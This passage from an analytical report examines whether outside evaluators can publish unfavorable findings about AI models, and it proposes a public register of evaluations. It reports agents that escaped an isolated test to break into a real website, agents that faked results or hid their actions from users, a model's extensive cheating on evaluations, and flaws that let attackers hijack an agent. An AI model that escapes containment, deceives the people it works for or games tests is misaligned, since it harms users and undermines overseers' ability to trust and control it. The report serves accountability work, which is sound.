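Evaluators published seven of the ten findings themselves. The developers published the other three, and could choose the title, the context and the date. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI made this public in September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which presented it as an example of how cooperation with governments improves security. That is a fair description of repaired flaws. CAISI might have described them the same way, or it might have asked how the product came to be on sale with them.

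OpenAI also published Irregular's finding in its own words. On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that models had reached the public internet during a test meant to be isolated and had broken into a real website that they misidentified as part of the exercise. OpenAI announced this on 4 August, in the same post as its response to AISI.

The two accounts of the AISI incident show what readers can miss when they rely on a developer's account. AISI named both models. OpenAI described Sol's two actions and said the rest involved models from "another lab". Competitors may have good reasons not to name each other, but someone who read only OpenAI's post would not know that Anthropic's model had done most of the damage.

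Sometimes an evaluator can publish a finding but not identify the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a system known publicly only by OpenAI's term for it, "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI also redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the model. If OpenAI later sold a closely related model, readers might not recognize the connection.

Pooling findings can have a similar effect. METR's May report covered 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by faking results or hiding what they had done. The total shows that more than one company has the problem, but customers can't tell from it alone which company's agents to worry about. Sharing the embarrassment may have made it easier for the four companies to take part.

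Google disclosed even less in 2025. Its documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged that outside groups had tested the model but did not name them or describe their findings in much detail. Readers therefore could not ask them whether Google's summary was fair, or tell whether the testers had raised serious objections or found nothing alarming.

### Why published reports cannot measure suppression

Suppose outsiders complete 100 evaluations of unreleased models, and half of them are unfavorable. If all 100 reports are published, half the published reports will be unfavorable.

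If instead 75 of the 100 evaluations are unfavorable, and developers or nervous evaluators withhold 50 of those, the public sees 25 unfavorable reports and 25 favorable ones. Half the published reports are again unfavorable, although this time two thirds of the unfavorable reports were withheld.

In general, let *u* be the share of evaluations that are unfavorable and *s* the share of those that vanish. The published reports then make up 1 − *us* of all evaluations, and the unfavorable ones among them make up *u*(1 − *s*). So the share of published reports that are unfavorable is

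*v* = *u*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *us*)

The public can observe *v* at best, and one equation cannot determine both *u* and *s*. Solving for *s*, the share missing from the record, gives *s* = (*u* − *v*) / (*u*(1 − *v*)). The table shows some combinations of *u* and *s* that would each make half of the public record unfavorable.

| Evaluations that are really unfavorable | Unfavorable evaluations that vanish | Published reports that are unfavorable |
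|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 50% |

The published record could therefore look frank even if a great deal were suppressed. The ten cases at the start of this section are even weaker evidence about the rate, because they include no favorable reports.

The calculation assumes that evaluators publish every favorable result. In practice, they may not write up a dull one. If 50 of 100 evaluations are unfavorable, and evaluators publish all of those but only half of the favorable ones, then 50 of the 75 published reports, or 67%, are unfavorable. The published record can therefore make models look either better or worse than they are.

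A public register that listed evaluations when they began would distinguish the first two scenarios. It would list 100 evaluations in both, but the public could find 100 reports in the first and only 50 in the second. AISI's public list of its work can't serve this purpose because it includes only finished posts. A register of a lab's own studies would similarly reveal the unpublished ones.

The register would not show what the missing reports contained. With 25 unfavorable reports published and 50 reports missing, the number of unfavorable evaluations could be anywhere from 25 to 75. Some reports may be missing because the developer canceled the model or the evaluator ran out of staff. An evaluator could narrow the range by giving a trusted third party a one-word verdict before the developer saw the report. The third party could later publish the totals.

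The developer might object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model to rivals. Using a code name, and adding the real name at release or after a fixed period, would mostly solve this problem. A harder problem is that some nondisclosure agreements treat their own terms as confidential, so a tester might need permission even to register. Developers would have to agree to the register in advance, or a law would have to require it.

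A register would also miss softened wording. METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report would count as published, although they changed its tone after feedback from OpenAI.

### What the cases have in common

Most of the ten findings came out under conditions that made publication easier. The Hugging Face attack was already public. The developers said they had at least largely dealt with the flaws CAISI found, Apollo's concerns about Opus 4 and the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. For METR's reviews of Anthropic and its report on four companies, the developers had agreed from the start that METR would publish its own judgment. Breaking such a promise over one bad result would itself be newsworthy.

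AISI's August report is a mixed case because the incident was new to most people but would have been hard to keep secret. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website for software projects, and AISI had to contact the site and others who were affected. Being caught hiding the incident would also have been worse than disclosing it.

The remaining two findings were neither already public nor already fixed. METR's report of extensive cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was awkward for OpenAI, but its overall judgment was favorable, and outsiders could look for cheating themselves in the released model. AISI's Astra result had no such mitigating factors. It contradicted the impression OpenAI had given at launch, and ordinary customers could not easily repeat the test because they cannot switch off the cyber filters. It is the strongest evidence in the table that outsiders can publish a new and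 unwelcome finding.

AISI's success may not be due to its contract, whose terms are not public. AISI is part of a government that OpenAI would not want to offend, and it does not need the company's money. A nonprofit with an identical contract might have been more cautious. The Astra report also came after months of news about misbehaving agents, when another such finding was less shocking than it would have been a year earlier.

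Every case in the table also began with a developer's consent. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed xAI in 2025, the company had commissioned no outside testing before release, so it could not have had an unfavorable pre-release report to suppress. Some companies may have more published unfavorable findings simply because they allowed more outside testing.

No evaluator in the ten cases concluded that a developer should withdraw a model already on sale, or published a conclusion that the developer was known to have tried to stop. Apollo came closest with its findings on Opus 4, but they concerned a version that Anthropic did not sell. Apollo plans two public reports on its work at OpenAI, which may provide a harder test of publication freedom.
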